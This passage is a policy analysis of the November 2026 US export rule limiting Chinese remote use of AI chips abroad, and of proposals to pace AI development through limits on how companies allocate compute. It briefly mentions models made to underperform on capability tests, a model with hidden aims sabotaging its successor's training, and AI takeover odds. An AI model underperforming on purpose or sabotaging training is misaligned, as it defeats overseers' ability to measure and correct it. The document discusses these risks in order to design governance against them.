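The test also applies to the data center as a whole. Suppose a cloud provider has 50,000 H100s at a site in Thailand and rents 800 of them to a company in Beijing. It then orders 10,000 more for a Thai bank. As the control is worded, the supplier needs a licence for the bank's chips too, because they will be used in a data center over the threshold. Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

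### How small the threshold is

The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s or roughly 330 B200s, which is very small by industry standards. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so a Chinese customer that rented five racks would take a data center past the threshold.

Developers usually describe data centers by their electrical power. An H100 needs around 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server around it, so the 760 that the threshold allows draw about one megawatt. A 100-megawatt data center could hold some 70,000 H100s, and Chinese customers could use just over 1% of them without triggering the licence requirement. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, counted about three gigawatts of data center capacity under construction in Malaysia alone, roughly 3,000 times the threshold. If an eight-chip server costs around $400,000,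 Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of purchases would come to about 92,000 chips, or 120 times as many as the threshold would allow at one site.

BIS wrote that it wanted to stop Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models, and the threshold is low enough to do that. Even at their peak 16-bit speed, which real training runs don't reach, 760 H100s would take about five months to complete a run of 10^25 operations and more than four years to complete one of 10^26, the size at which the Diffusion Rule's restrictions on training began.

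### Linked data centers

BIS counts "linked data centers" together to stop operators from avoiding the threshold for each data center by spreading one customer over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities on a common network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If Alder serves Chinese customers with 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Bangkok, each site is below the threshold on its own, but if it runs the two as one system, they count as 1,000 H100s and exceed it.

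Each unlinked site has its own threshold of 12 million TPP, so a provider with 50 separate data centers could serve Chinese companies with almost 38,000 H100s in total without crossing the threshold at any of them. In this respect, the control is looser than a limit on a company's total compute. A Chinese customer could likewise rent 700 chips from each of twenty unconnected operators.

To train one large model on those chips, the customer would have to connect the sites, which would probably make them count as linked. But it could run a finished model at each site separately, because the copies don't need to exchange data. So the rule probably constrains large training runs abroad more firmly than inference.

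### Knowledge and later changes of use

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. Under US export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. A server maker that never asks who will rent the chips is therefore taking a risk. BIS requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control.

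BIS also applies the control to transfers within a country, which include a change in how the owner uses the chips. This covers cases in which everyone was honest at the time of sale but the operator's business changed later. Suppose Alder opens a site in Johor for Malaysian banks, and a year later the banks leave and Alder offers 1,000 of the H100s they used to a laboratory in Shanghai. Alder needs a licence before it can provide the service, even though the chips stay where they are. According to Morrison Foerster, a company that had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export would need one too.

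BIS also removed the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by building a covered American chip into a server made in another country.

### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show each person. It reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters commercially because some of the largest Chinese customers abroad are retailers and social media companies.

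With this exception, BIS added a purpose test to a limit that otherwise depends on the customer. A customer may therefore need a licence for one kind of work but not for another, even on the same chip in the same building. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 3,000 H100s in a data center in Thailand and uses 2,500 to rank products and 500 to run a chatbot. If the ranking chips do not count towards the threshold, the data center's total is 500, which is below it. If the retailer switches 300 chips from ranking to the chatbot, the total rises to 800 and passes the threshold.

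The retailer can make that switch with a software command that the operator may never see, so the operator has to rely on the retailer's description of its work or find a way to check it. The two uses can also be hard to separate, because a shop might use one language model both to recommend products and to answer questions about them.

### Services that already existed

Data centers already above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving their Chinese customers. Under the regulation, an operator that does not obtain one will "face future export restrictions". BIS is thus threatening the operator's future supply of chips, which matters a great deal to a company that has to replace its chips every few years. Chips already on their way to a buyer got a shorter grace period, which ends on December 21 according to AIAIAI.FYI's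 *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of analysis by the firm SemiAnalysis.

The deadline was a change from BIS's May 2026 guidance, which told legitimate data center operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had "until further notice", according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) on the law firm blog CM Trade Law. In the November rule, BIS also made statements about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users. Morrison Foerster called these statements "significant but contestable", and they are part of a wider dispute over whether export law covers remote access at all.

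### Licences for five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customers are. BIS justified the choice of countries by citing a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. A government that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export control system.

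*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, notes that China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so the gap includes Taiwanese servers that reached China through other countries. The customs category also covers ordinary servers, which need no licence. But shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, and *No Red Flags* argues that only AI servers cost that much. This is good evidence that AI chips pass through both countries, but weaker evidence about Brazil, Singapore or Thailand.

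Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, provided that the exporter reports the shipments. A Malaysian, Japanese or French company that wants to build in Johor has to apply. BIS set no ceiling on the share of its compute that an American company may put in Malaysia, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have limited a large American provider to 7%. The customer limit applies worldwide, so an American company still can't fill its Malaysian data center with Chinese tenants.

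This preference for American owners affects who builds in the five countries without setting any quota. How much it affects them depends on how readily BIS grants licences to everyone else. If approval takes two weeks, a local firm loses little, but if it takes a year, American providers will have taken the best sites and much of the electricity.

### The division of chips in the Gulf

The United States has negotiated with Persian Gulf governments over how to divide chips between American and local companies. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Emirati company G42 would get 100,000 of them, and the rest would go to American companies building data centers in the country, such as Microsoft and Oracle.

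These figures came from a draft that the two governments were still negotiating, and the 80/20 split is not part of the export regulations. A company would have to follow it only if BIS wrote it into that company's licence or refused licences that would breach it. BIS could do either, because exports of advanced chips to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia require a licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. G42's limit was about a third of the annual amount in the Reuters report, and it did not depend on how many chips American companies had brought in.

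G42's fifth could be a percentage of each year's chips or a fixed annual number, and the reported figures are consistent with either reading. If American companies import only 200,000 chips in a year, an 80/20 split would allow G42 50,000, whereas a fixed allowance of 100,000 would give it a third of the total. The figures also cover who would receive the chips, not who would use them, so an American provider could own a chip in Abu Dhabi and rent it to an Emirati customer.

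American officials have considered a general version of this bargain. According to a press report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki, an earlier draft rule would have based requirements on the size of the export. Exports of up to 1,000 GB300s would have received a fairly simple review. If one company was to own more than 200,000 in one country, the host government would have had to make security promises and "matching" investments in American AI. The draft did not specify the ratio of investment to chips.

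### The first weeks of the November rule

Suppliers reacted to the November rule almost immediately. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. AIAIAI.FYI reported on December 5 that SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business.

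Lenders also became cautious. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, summarised a Bloomberg report of November 25 on four loans, together worth $7.8 billion, for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent. The loans were delayed, faced extra reviews or lacked lenders, but Bloomberg had found no cancelled deals. *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026) put the region's data centre lending boom at $48 billion and reported that, by early December, some banks wanted proof of a US export licence before releasing money for chips. Banks that set this condition in effect help BIS enforce the rule, and they can do so faster than inspectors.

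Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and the projects most at risk are those that depend on demand from Chinese firms, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026).

Most of these reports concern delays, and they cover little more than two weeks. They also mix the effects of two requirements. The halt in shipments results from the list of newly restricted countries and would have affected even a data center with no Chinese customers. The trouble with loans for ByteDance's and Alibaba's suppliers is probably due more to the customer limit. If BIS grants licences quickly, much of the delayed business could resume in 2027.

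### Objections and the government's answers

Companies had no chance to comment before the rule took effect, but BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggested that companies focus their comments on the size of the threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites. An operator could reasonably object that the one-megawatt limit catches ordinary business customers as well as developers of advanced models. For example, a Chinese carmaker that rents 800 H100s to design parts counts the same as an AI laboratory. BIS's exception for recommender systems only partly addresses this objection.

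BIS responded to the broader complaint that it is restricting a service by saying that the rule brings remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, made a similar argument in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The argument is persuasive for large training runs, where the user gains nearly everything it would get from owning the chips. It is weaker for short rentals, because a provider can cut off a renter's access at any time but can't take back a chip already shipped to China.

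BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

Other critics think the rule is too narrow. It applies to data centers abroad, and Nanos and colleagues pointed out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from China. Alder could therefore close its Chinese customers' accounts in Johor and offer them the same number of chips in Texas. American courts and inspectors could at least reach those chips, but the customers would have just as much compute. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would clarify when foreign use of chips in the United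 States falls under export controls. According to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026), lawmakers were also trying to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill.

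## What would a limit on the purpose of computing require?

A purpose limit needs a definition of every permitted use, tight enough that a company cannot comply by relabelling its research. The November 2026 export rule contains one small example, the exception for recommender systems. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would go much further and govern how a leading AI company divides all its compute among customers, safety research and the development of new models. These proposals were mostly meant for domestic regulation, but if export law allows such a condition at all, an export licence that included it would depend on the same definitions.

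### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means delaying when AI systems reach a given level of capability. The Institute for Progress (IFP) read the letter as based on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that automation would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good response.

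IFP found empirical support for the first claim. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and the length of the software tasks that models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. IFP judged the other two claims harder to measure and more dependent on qualitative argument. It was also unclear whether automation was already speeding up progress, since independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August. OpenAI has since released a graph of how well its models predict text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) see a "remarkable acceleration" in the graph over the past year or so.

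The letter left open what pacing would involve. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and that supporting the idea is much easier than defending any of the flawed mechanisms for doing it. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, had proposed several tentative mechanisms in August after about a week's work. Its minimum shares of computing capacity for inference and safety research are the most fully specified purpose limit so far.

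### One million chips under the August proposal

Under the August proposal, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute for external inference. At least another 25% would have to go to published safety research or be donated to outside safety nonprofits. That would leave at most 5% for AI R&D, which includes experiments, training runs and AI systems doing research. Suppose Birch, the laboratory in earlier examples, now has one million H100-equivalents. It would have to use at least 700,000 to serve customers and at least 250,000 for published safety research or donations, leaving at most 50,000 to develop better models.

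The size of this change would depend on how Birch uses its compute today. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a newer design from the same group, includes two sample disclosures, one for an unrestricted company and one for the same company after it has moved most of its compute out of capability research. The table applies the percentages in those disclosures to Birch's million chips.

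| Use | Sample company, no limit | August proposal | Sample company, after reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D | 660,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| External inference | 190,000 | 700,000 | 510,000 |
| Safety and other non-capability research | 40,000 | 250,000 | 110,000 |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 40,000 | no category | 110,000 |
| Idle | 70,000 | no category | 70,000 |

If Birch resembled the sample company, the August proposal would cut its research compute to a thirteenth. Birch would also have to sell almost four times as much inference as before. It could probably find the customers by lowering its prices, but perhaps not within a few months.

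The two empty cells in the August column matter because the minimums add up to 95%. A company with 7% of its chips idle (spare, broken or not yet running) has only 93% in use. If the law counted installed chips, Birch would break it even if it did no research. The law would have to count only compute in use, or set a ceiling on AI R&D instead of minimums for everything else. Larsen and Dean chose a ceiling, with 15% as their main example. That would let Birch use up to 150,000 chips for research and divide the other 850,000 as it liked.

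Their sample figures illustrate a format and do not describe any real company. Outsiders have to estimate how companies actually divide their computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out a method for estimating the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI use for research and for inference. The method counts the chips each developer uses, including rented ones.

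According to Epoch AI, the final training run accounts for a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest includes experiments, many of which fail or can't start until others finish. A limit on final training runs alone would therefore leave most research compute unrestricted.

Birch's 50,000 research chips could still complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days at peak 16-bit speed. But Birch would need the same chips for the experiments it uses to decide what to train. If a tenth of the chips were free for the final run, it would take nearly eight months.

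### Why a 100% inference minimum is a pause

The AI Futures Project also describes a simpler version, in which the minimum for external inference is 100%. Birch could use its chips only to run existing models for customers, and would have to switch off the rest. It could not train new models, test new algorithms or let its own AI agents do research. Customers would keep the products they already have, and could probably use them more, since the chips previously used for research could now only serve customers.

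This version needs fewer definitions than the 70% version because it forbids both safety research and capability research, so nobody has to distinguish between them. The AI Futures Project regards it as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume. The group would prefer to allow some safety research during a pause, but that would again require distinguishing it from capability research.

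A pause of this kind would prevent large-scale training while it lasted, but companies could make up some of the delay afterwards. Human researchers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently during the pause, since that work needs little computing. A company that saw the pause coming could also generate a large stock of training data beforehand and use it once the pause ended.

### What counts as external inference

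If the law requires a minimum share of compute for inference, any minimum below 100% gives a company a reason to disguise research as inference, and modern training makes that easy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the company adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well. Producing the attempts is inference, even though they are used to train the next model. If the law required 70% of compute for inference of any sort, Birch could count generating training data towards the 70%.

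The AI Futures Project therefore defines the permitted use by who the customer is, so that only external inference counts towards the 70%. Birch would still have two obvious ways to get training data from that inference. An outside firm could rent Birch's model as an ordinary customer, generate and grade millions of attempts, and sell them to Birch. Or Birch could train on the records of what its real customers asked and what the model answered. To prevent both, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from anyone, and not to train on customer data or anything else they keep from external inference.

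A drawback of these bars is that Birch could not train on conversations in which its model gave a customer bad advice, even to stop the model from doing so again. The scope of the first bar is also unclear, because much of the text on the internet now comes from AI systems, and a company that buys a collection of web pages buys some of that text.

The bars also do not clearly cover services other than data. Suppose Birch rents 100,000 chips' worth of its coding agents to a rival, the rival rents the same amount of its own agents to Birch, and each uses the other's agents to write research software. Each company would count the compute it supplies for the other's research as inference for an external customer, and it is unclear whether a finished program is "AI-generated data". Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, lists research on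 another company's models among the things an auditor would have to rule out.

Larsen and Dean allow such uses but count them, whereas August's design forbids them. They put inference that serves a customer but later feeds into training in the capability column. In the sample disclosure without a limit, this is 2% of all compute, or 20,000 of Birch's chips. Birch could keep learning from its customers, but each chip-hour it learned from would count against its research allowance. This seems the better rule because it allows useful corrections without giving Birch extra compute for research, though Birch would have to trace which conversations ended up in which training run.

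### Publication in place of a judgment of intent

Safety research is harder to define than inference. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer and also easier to sell. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be mixed in this way, and expects a regulator to know much less about any given project than the company does. Its 25% minimum therefore counts research for any purpose, as long as the company publishes it, including the code and the results.

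The publication requirement, which the AI Futures Project credits to the researcher Evan Hubinger, is meant to remove the reward for cheating. Suppose Birch has four equally advanced rivals and finds a trick that makes training 5% cheaper. If it did the work within its R&D allowance, it can keep the trick to itself. If it used safety compute, it has to publish the trick, so all five companies save 5% but only Birch has paid for the experiments. Birch would therefore do better to spend its safety compute on safety.

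This reasoning concerns Birch's lead over its rivals, but the limit is meant to slow all of them. After publication, training is 5% cheaper across the industry. The AI Futures Project accepts that some of this would happen. In its modelling, it assumes that the 25% for safety adds as much to progress as another 5% of compute for AI R&D, which would double the effective research share to 10%.

Publication can also make the safety research worse. A company will not want to run experiments on its best production code if they will be published, because its competitors could read the code. Researchers might then study older or simpler systems and learn less about the ones that matter. The August proposal tries to reduce this problem by letting companies withhold some code with prior approval, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for further redactions,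 and the auditors would see the full records and make sure that any advance in capabilities was still published.

Because nobody has tried this, the AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of around 5%, low enough that little would go wrong if companies used all of that capacity for capabilities work. The government would adjust the publication rules until they produced useful safety work, and only then raise the minimum towards 25%. But with 70% for inference and 5% for safety, Birch could still use 250,000 chips for AI R&D, five times as many as in the full design. To limit AI R&D to 5% from the start, the government would have to set the initial inference minimum at 90%.

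The group considers another approach competitive. Auditors would judge whether a project is safety research, estimate how much the company could gain from any of the project's capability insights, and set the minimum accordingly. That would protect trade secrets, but it would require the judgments that publication was meant to avoid.

The November design goes back to classifying projects but counts doubtful cases against the company. Any work with a positive effect on capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen (2026) concede in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the design's website, that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. They would have each company describe a random sample of perhaps 30 of the projects it had classified as non-capability work, weighted toward larger ones, so that outsiders could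 see what it had put in that category. Read strictly, their definition would put a good deal of valuable safety work under the ceiling, where it would compete with ordinary product development for chips.

### Who gives up the compute for safety

A safety minimum can take compute from capability research or from customers, and the August proposal takes it from research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan, compares the two sources. Taking compute from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models. The better source depends on how much customers stand to gain when the period of rapid development ends. If they would gain a lot, they lose a lot by waiting, and the compute should come from customers.

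In Gan's baseline, a safety programme that customers fund, and that does most of its work early, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Rules that also cut capability research lower the probability by at most one more percentage point. These results do not settle whether research should be cut to 5%, because Gan's regulator has a deadline for every capability milestone, so the model cannot show what a long delay would achieve. The model also assumes how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. Gan finds that a company loses little by committing to a constant share before it knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also advances capabilities. The AI Futures Project's low starting share guards against that possibility.

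### Conditional limits

IFP proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI R&D are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff out of those activities. The company could use them instead for inference and new applications, for making models safer, or for strengthening society's defences, for example against cyberattacks. IFP would not fix any share of compute in advance.

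Birch could keep using its 660,000 research chips as long as it stayed below the threshold. Above the threshold, it would have to cut back only the dangerous activities, so a team using AI to design batteries would probably notice no change. IFP stresses that capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. Its criteria for any measure include that it should have few downsides if the risks never materialise and should not put cautious companies at a disadvantage.

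A conditional limit is politically attractive because people who doubt that AI can automate its own development can agree to a threshold they never expect anyone to reach. But IFP has not named a threshold or an amount of compute to move, so its proposal postpones the most difficult decisions. The limit might also take effect too late. In the worst case IFP considers, models make large jumps in capability every week or even every day, so a company would pass well beyond a threshold very soon after crossing it.

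### Ceilings on training operations

An absolute ceiling applies regardless of a company's size or how it divides its chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. It was drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

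For a company of Birch's size, this is far stricter than a 5% share. At peak speed, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A million H100s would complete it in 17 minutes, and Birch's 50,000 research chips could do it in under six hours. Birch could still use its whole fleet to run existing models for customers. An owner of 16 H100s outside the monitored sites would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

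A ceiling on each run does not limit how many small runs a company makes, and researchers use small runs to find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a fixed level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would fit under the ceiling in a little over two years. A single invention can bring a larger gain. The same research put the gain from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, at a factor of 7.2. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms, which its authors admit is controversial.

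Lifland reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. If a government delays large training runs but lets research continue, unused improvements accumulate, which Lifland calls a "software overhang". Others could steal these improvements before the government approves a run, and capabilities could jump once it does. A share limit on all AI R&D partly avoids this because it also slows experiments.

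A company could also face a limit on its models' results. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree not to pass certain levels of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Larsen and colleagues think this would be good but weaker than other forms of pacing. It would not require anyone to account for a company's chips, but a developer could game the measure, which also does not capture advances made after the first stage of training.

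### Limits on which models may do research

The AI Futures Project's third option would let a company use an AI model for AI R&D only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Suppose Birch finishes training a model on March 1. It could sell the model to customers that day, but its research teams would have to use older models until December 1. The option would not limit the amount of compute, so Birch could still use all its million chips for research.

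One advantage is that the public would get each model before the company could use it to build the next. Another is that a new model with hidden aims would have no early chance to sabotage the training of its successor. People who doubt that AI can speed up AI research should also object less, because they would expect companies to give up very little under the rule.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that the end of training is hard to define. Companies keep adjusting a model after its release, and each adjustment is a little more training. If small changes don't restart the nine months, a company could improve an old model until it was as good as a new one. If they do, Birch has a reason not to fix a known fault in month eight.

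Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version of this rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use that model for research on the capabilities of future models. Amodei proposed a period of 60 to 90 days for legislation, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

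The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Even six waits of 90 days would total only about a year and a half, and less if the company could use the waits to prepare the next run with older models.

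### A bill that combines two limits

In early December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would impose a purpose limit and a waiting period from April 1, 2027. Companies could use no more than a set percentage of their compute for frontier AI R&D. They would also have to wait a set time after last changing a model's weights before using the model for that research. The bill leaves both numbers blank. It applies to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past year and have trained a model using more than 10^25 operations.

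Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, which makes their criticisms of it more credible. Their main concern about the bill's wording, in *Analyzing SB 27*, is that both limits cover only models above 10^25 operations. Algorithms improve so quickly that a new model just under that size may outperform a larger one from several months earlier, so a company could do its research with small new models and never have to wait. If the cap also ignored work on small models, Birch could move whole research programmes outside it.

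The bill also counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them, so a company with several types of chip could choose the method and the assignment of chips that made its research share look smallest. Start-ups could do AI research with a large developer's models without any of it counting towards the developer's cap, and the results might then reach the developer. The August proposal's definition of external inference has the same gap, but with a rival rather than a start-up doing the research.

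The spending threshold would probably leave most of the world's AI compute outside the bill. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world total at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together, including Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta, used less than half. This may not matter much for a rule about the most advanced models, as long as companies below the threshold are not doing research for those above it.

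### How much time a limit would buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. By this they mean a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. They think the extra year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

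The modelling for the August proposal starts later, when AI fully automates software engineering. It assumes that from then on companies use 70% of compute for customers, 25% for published safety research and 5% for AI R&D, and that the published research leaks another 5% worth of progress. The calculation uses the group's forecasting model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), with the median assumptions of two of the group's forecasters as the baseline.

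That model is open to serious doubt. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that it has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them, which governs whether progress on longer tasks keeps speeding up, could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Any slowdown estimate that starts from that date is therefore uncertain too. METR's alternative has eight parameters, but it forecasts when automation will arrive and does not test a compute limit.

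*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a rough check from a different line of work. It assumes that progress follows the growth of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the length of tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. If the share of compute used for research is held constant, research compute still grows with the fleet. If Birch cut its research share from 66% to 15% and its fleet doubled every year, its research compute would return to its old level after about two years. Research would continue in the meantime, so a delay of roughly a year is at least plausible. None of this rests on an experiment in which a company worked under such a cap.

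The AI Futures Project objects to constant shares because they add most of their time at low levels of capability. Suppose that at full speed the first stage after automated coding takes 12 months, the second takes four and the third takes one, because better AI researchers work faster. A cap that makes every stage three times as long adds 24 months to the first stage, eight to the second and only two to the third. The group would prefer to add the most time to the last stage, which it thinks is the most dangerous and the one in which extra time is worth most, since more capable AI systems could help with safety research. A waiting period of fixed length does better in this respect because it slows a company most when new generations come quickly.

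Spending more time at lower levels may still be useful, because a slower start limits what rivals can steal from a company that cannot yet protect its models. Shares also apply equally to every company, so a hostile government would find it hard to use them against one it disliked. But the AI Futures Project considers a direct limit on risk ideal, if assessors could estimate the risk competently. In its example, a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and limiting each company's risk to about 1% per month would reduce this to around 40%.

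By December, the group wanted a stronger measure than any of these limits. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI R&D as soon as possible and using the pause to negotiate an international slowdown, on the grounds that making the risk very small would take many years.

A government that kept using limits based on shares could reduce their weakness at high capability levels by lowering the share allowed for research as models improved, for example from 20% to 5% and then to 1%. The August proposal already recommends adjusting the minimums in response to measured capabilities. Companies would then have a reason to make their models underperform on the tests, though the AI Futures Project expects that auditors could detect this by briefly training a model on the tested tasks and seeing how much its scores rise.

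## Can export-control law limit what a company computes?

Export-control law can limit how a company uses American chips abroad, but it gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) very little power over an American company that uses its own chips in the United States. Most of BIS's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the act authorises the bureau to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction. BIS can also list foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security and foreign policy, and restrict shipments to them.

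### Chips that stay in the United States

Under the act, an item is a commodity, software or technology, and exporting an item means sending it out of the United States. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

Suppose Birch has 100,000 chips in Texas and switches them from serving customers to training a new model. Nothing has crossed a border, and the change of use did not happen in a foreign country, so BIS has no transaction to license. BIS also could not have intervened when Birch bought the chips, because even though TSMC may have made them in Taiwan, a shipment from Taiwan to Texas is an import.

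The act does cover some activity inside the United States. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export, but this rule limits what Birch's employees can see, not how much Birch computes. BIS can also control what Americans do, at home or abroad, in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military or intelligence services. It could therefore stop Birch from training a model in Texas for Chinese military intelligence, but it could not use this power to limit Birch's ordinary research to 20% of its chips.

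### Conditions on a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to a licence about what happens to the chips after delivery. Suppose Alder applies to send 10,000 chips to its data center in Abu Dhabi. BIS could approve the shipment on condition that Alder uses no more than 20% of the chip-hours for training. The condition would bind Alder from the day it used the licence, and Alder would have to pass it on in writing to anyone else it applied to. BIS did something similar in January 2026, when it made exports to China depend on what cloud providers there do with model weights.

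Breaking a licence condition violates export law. A person who does so wilfully faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil penalties do not require intent, and the maximum for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. For 1,000 H100s in eight-chip servers at $400,000 per server, the transaction is worth $50 million and the maximum civil penalty is $100 million. BIS can also bar a violator from receiving American exports, which may worry a foreign operator more than a fine that American courts would struggle to collect.

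BIS can impose conditions only on companies that need a licence, and fewer companies need one since the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS restored the older licence requirements for three groups of countries and added five more countries. Alder still needs a licence for chips in Abu Dhabi, but not in France. It doesn't need one for Malaysia either, provided that Alder is American and the exporter reports the shipments. If Alder dislikes a condition on its Abu Dhabi chips, it can build elsewhere.

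BIS could try to make the Abu Dhabi licence depend on what Alder does with its chips in Texas. Alder could reasonably object, because the act is meant to control items that go abroad. BIS would have to show how research in Texas makes the export more dangerous, perhaps by arguing that Alder would run the resulting models in Abu Dhabi, where someone could steal them.

### Validated end user status

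Approval as a validated end user is a better basis for limits on all of a company's chips. The company accepts continuing obligations in exchange for shipments without individual licences, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can judge its conduct over years and across sites.

The obligations apply only to companies that seek the status, and last as long as a company holds it. Besides imposing the ordinary penalties, BIS can revoke the status, and the company would then have to apply for approval of each shipment again.

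BIS had no general power to order an American provider to keep at least 50% of its compute in the United States, but the Diffusion Rule made easier exports depend on the provider doing so. BIS could limit how compute is used in the same way, by approving Birch only if it kept AI R&D below a set share of its worldwide compute. But an approval is worth having only if the alternative is a slow or uncertain licence. The worldwide licence requirement is gone, so a company that builds mostly in the United States and Europe has little reason to accept a limit on its research.

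### End-use controls and the May 2025 statement

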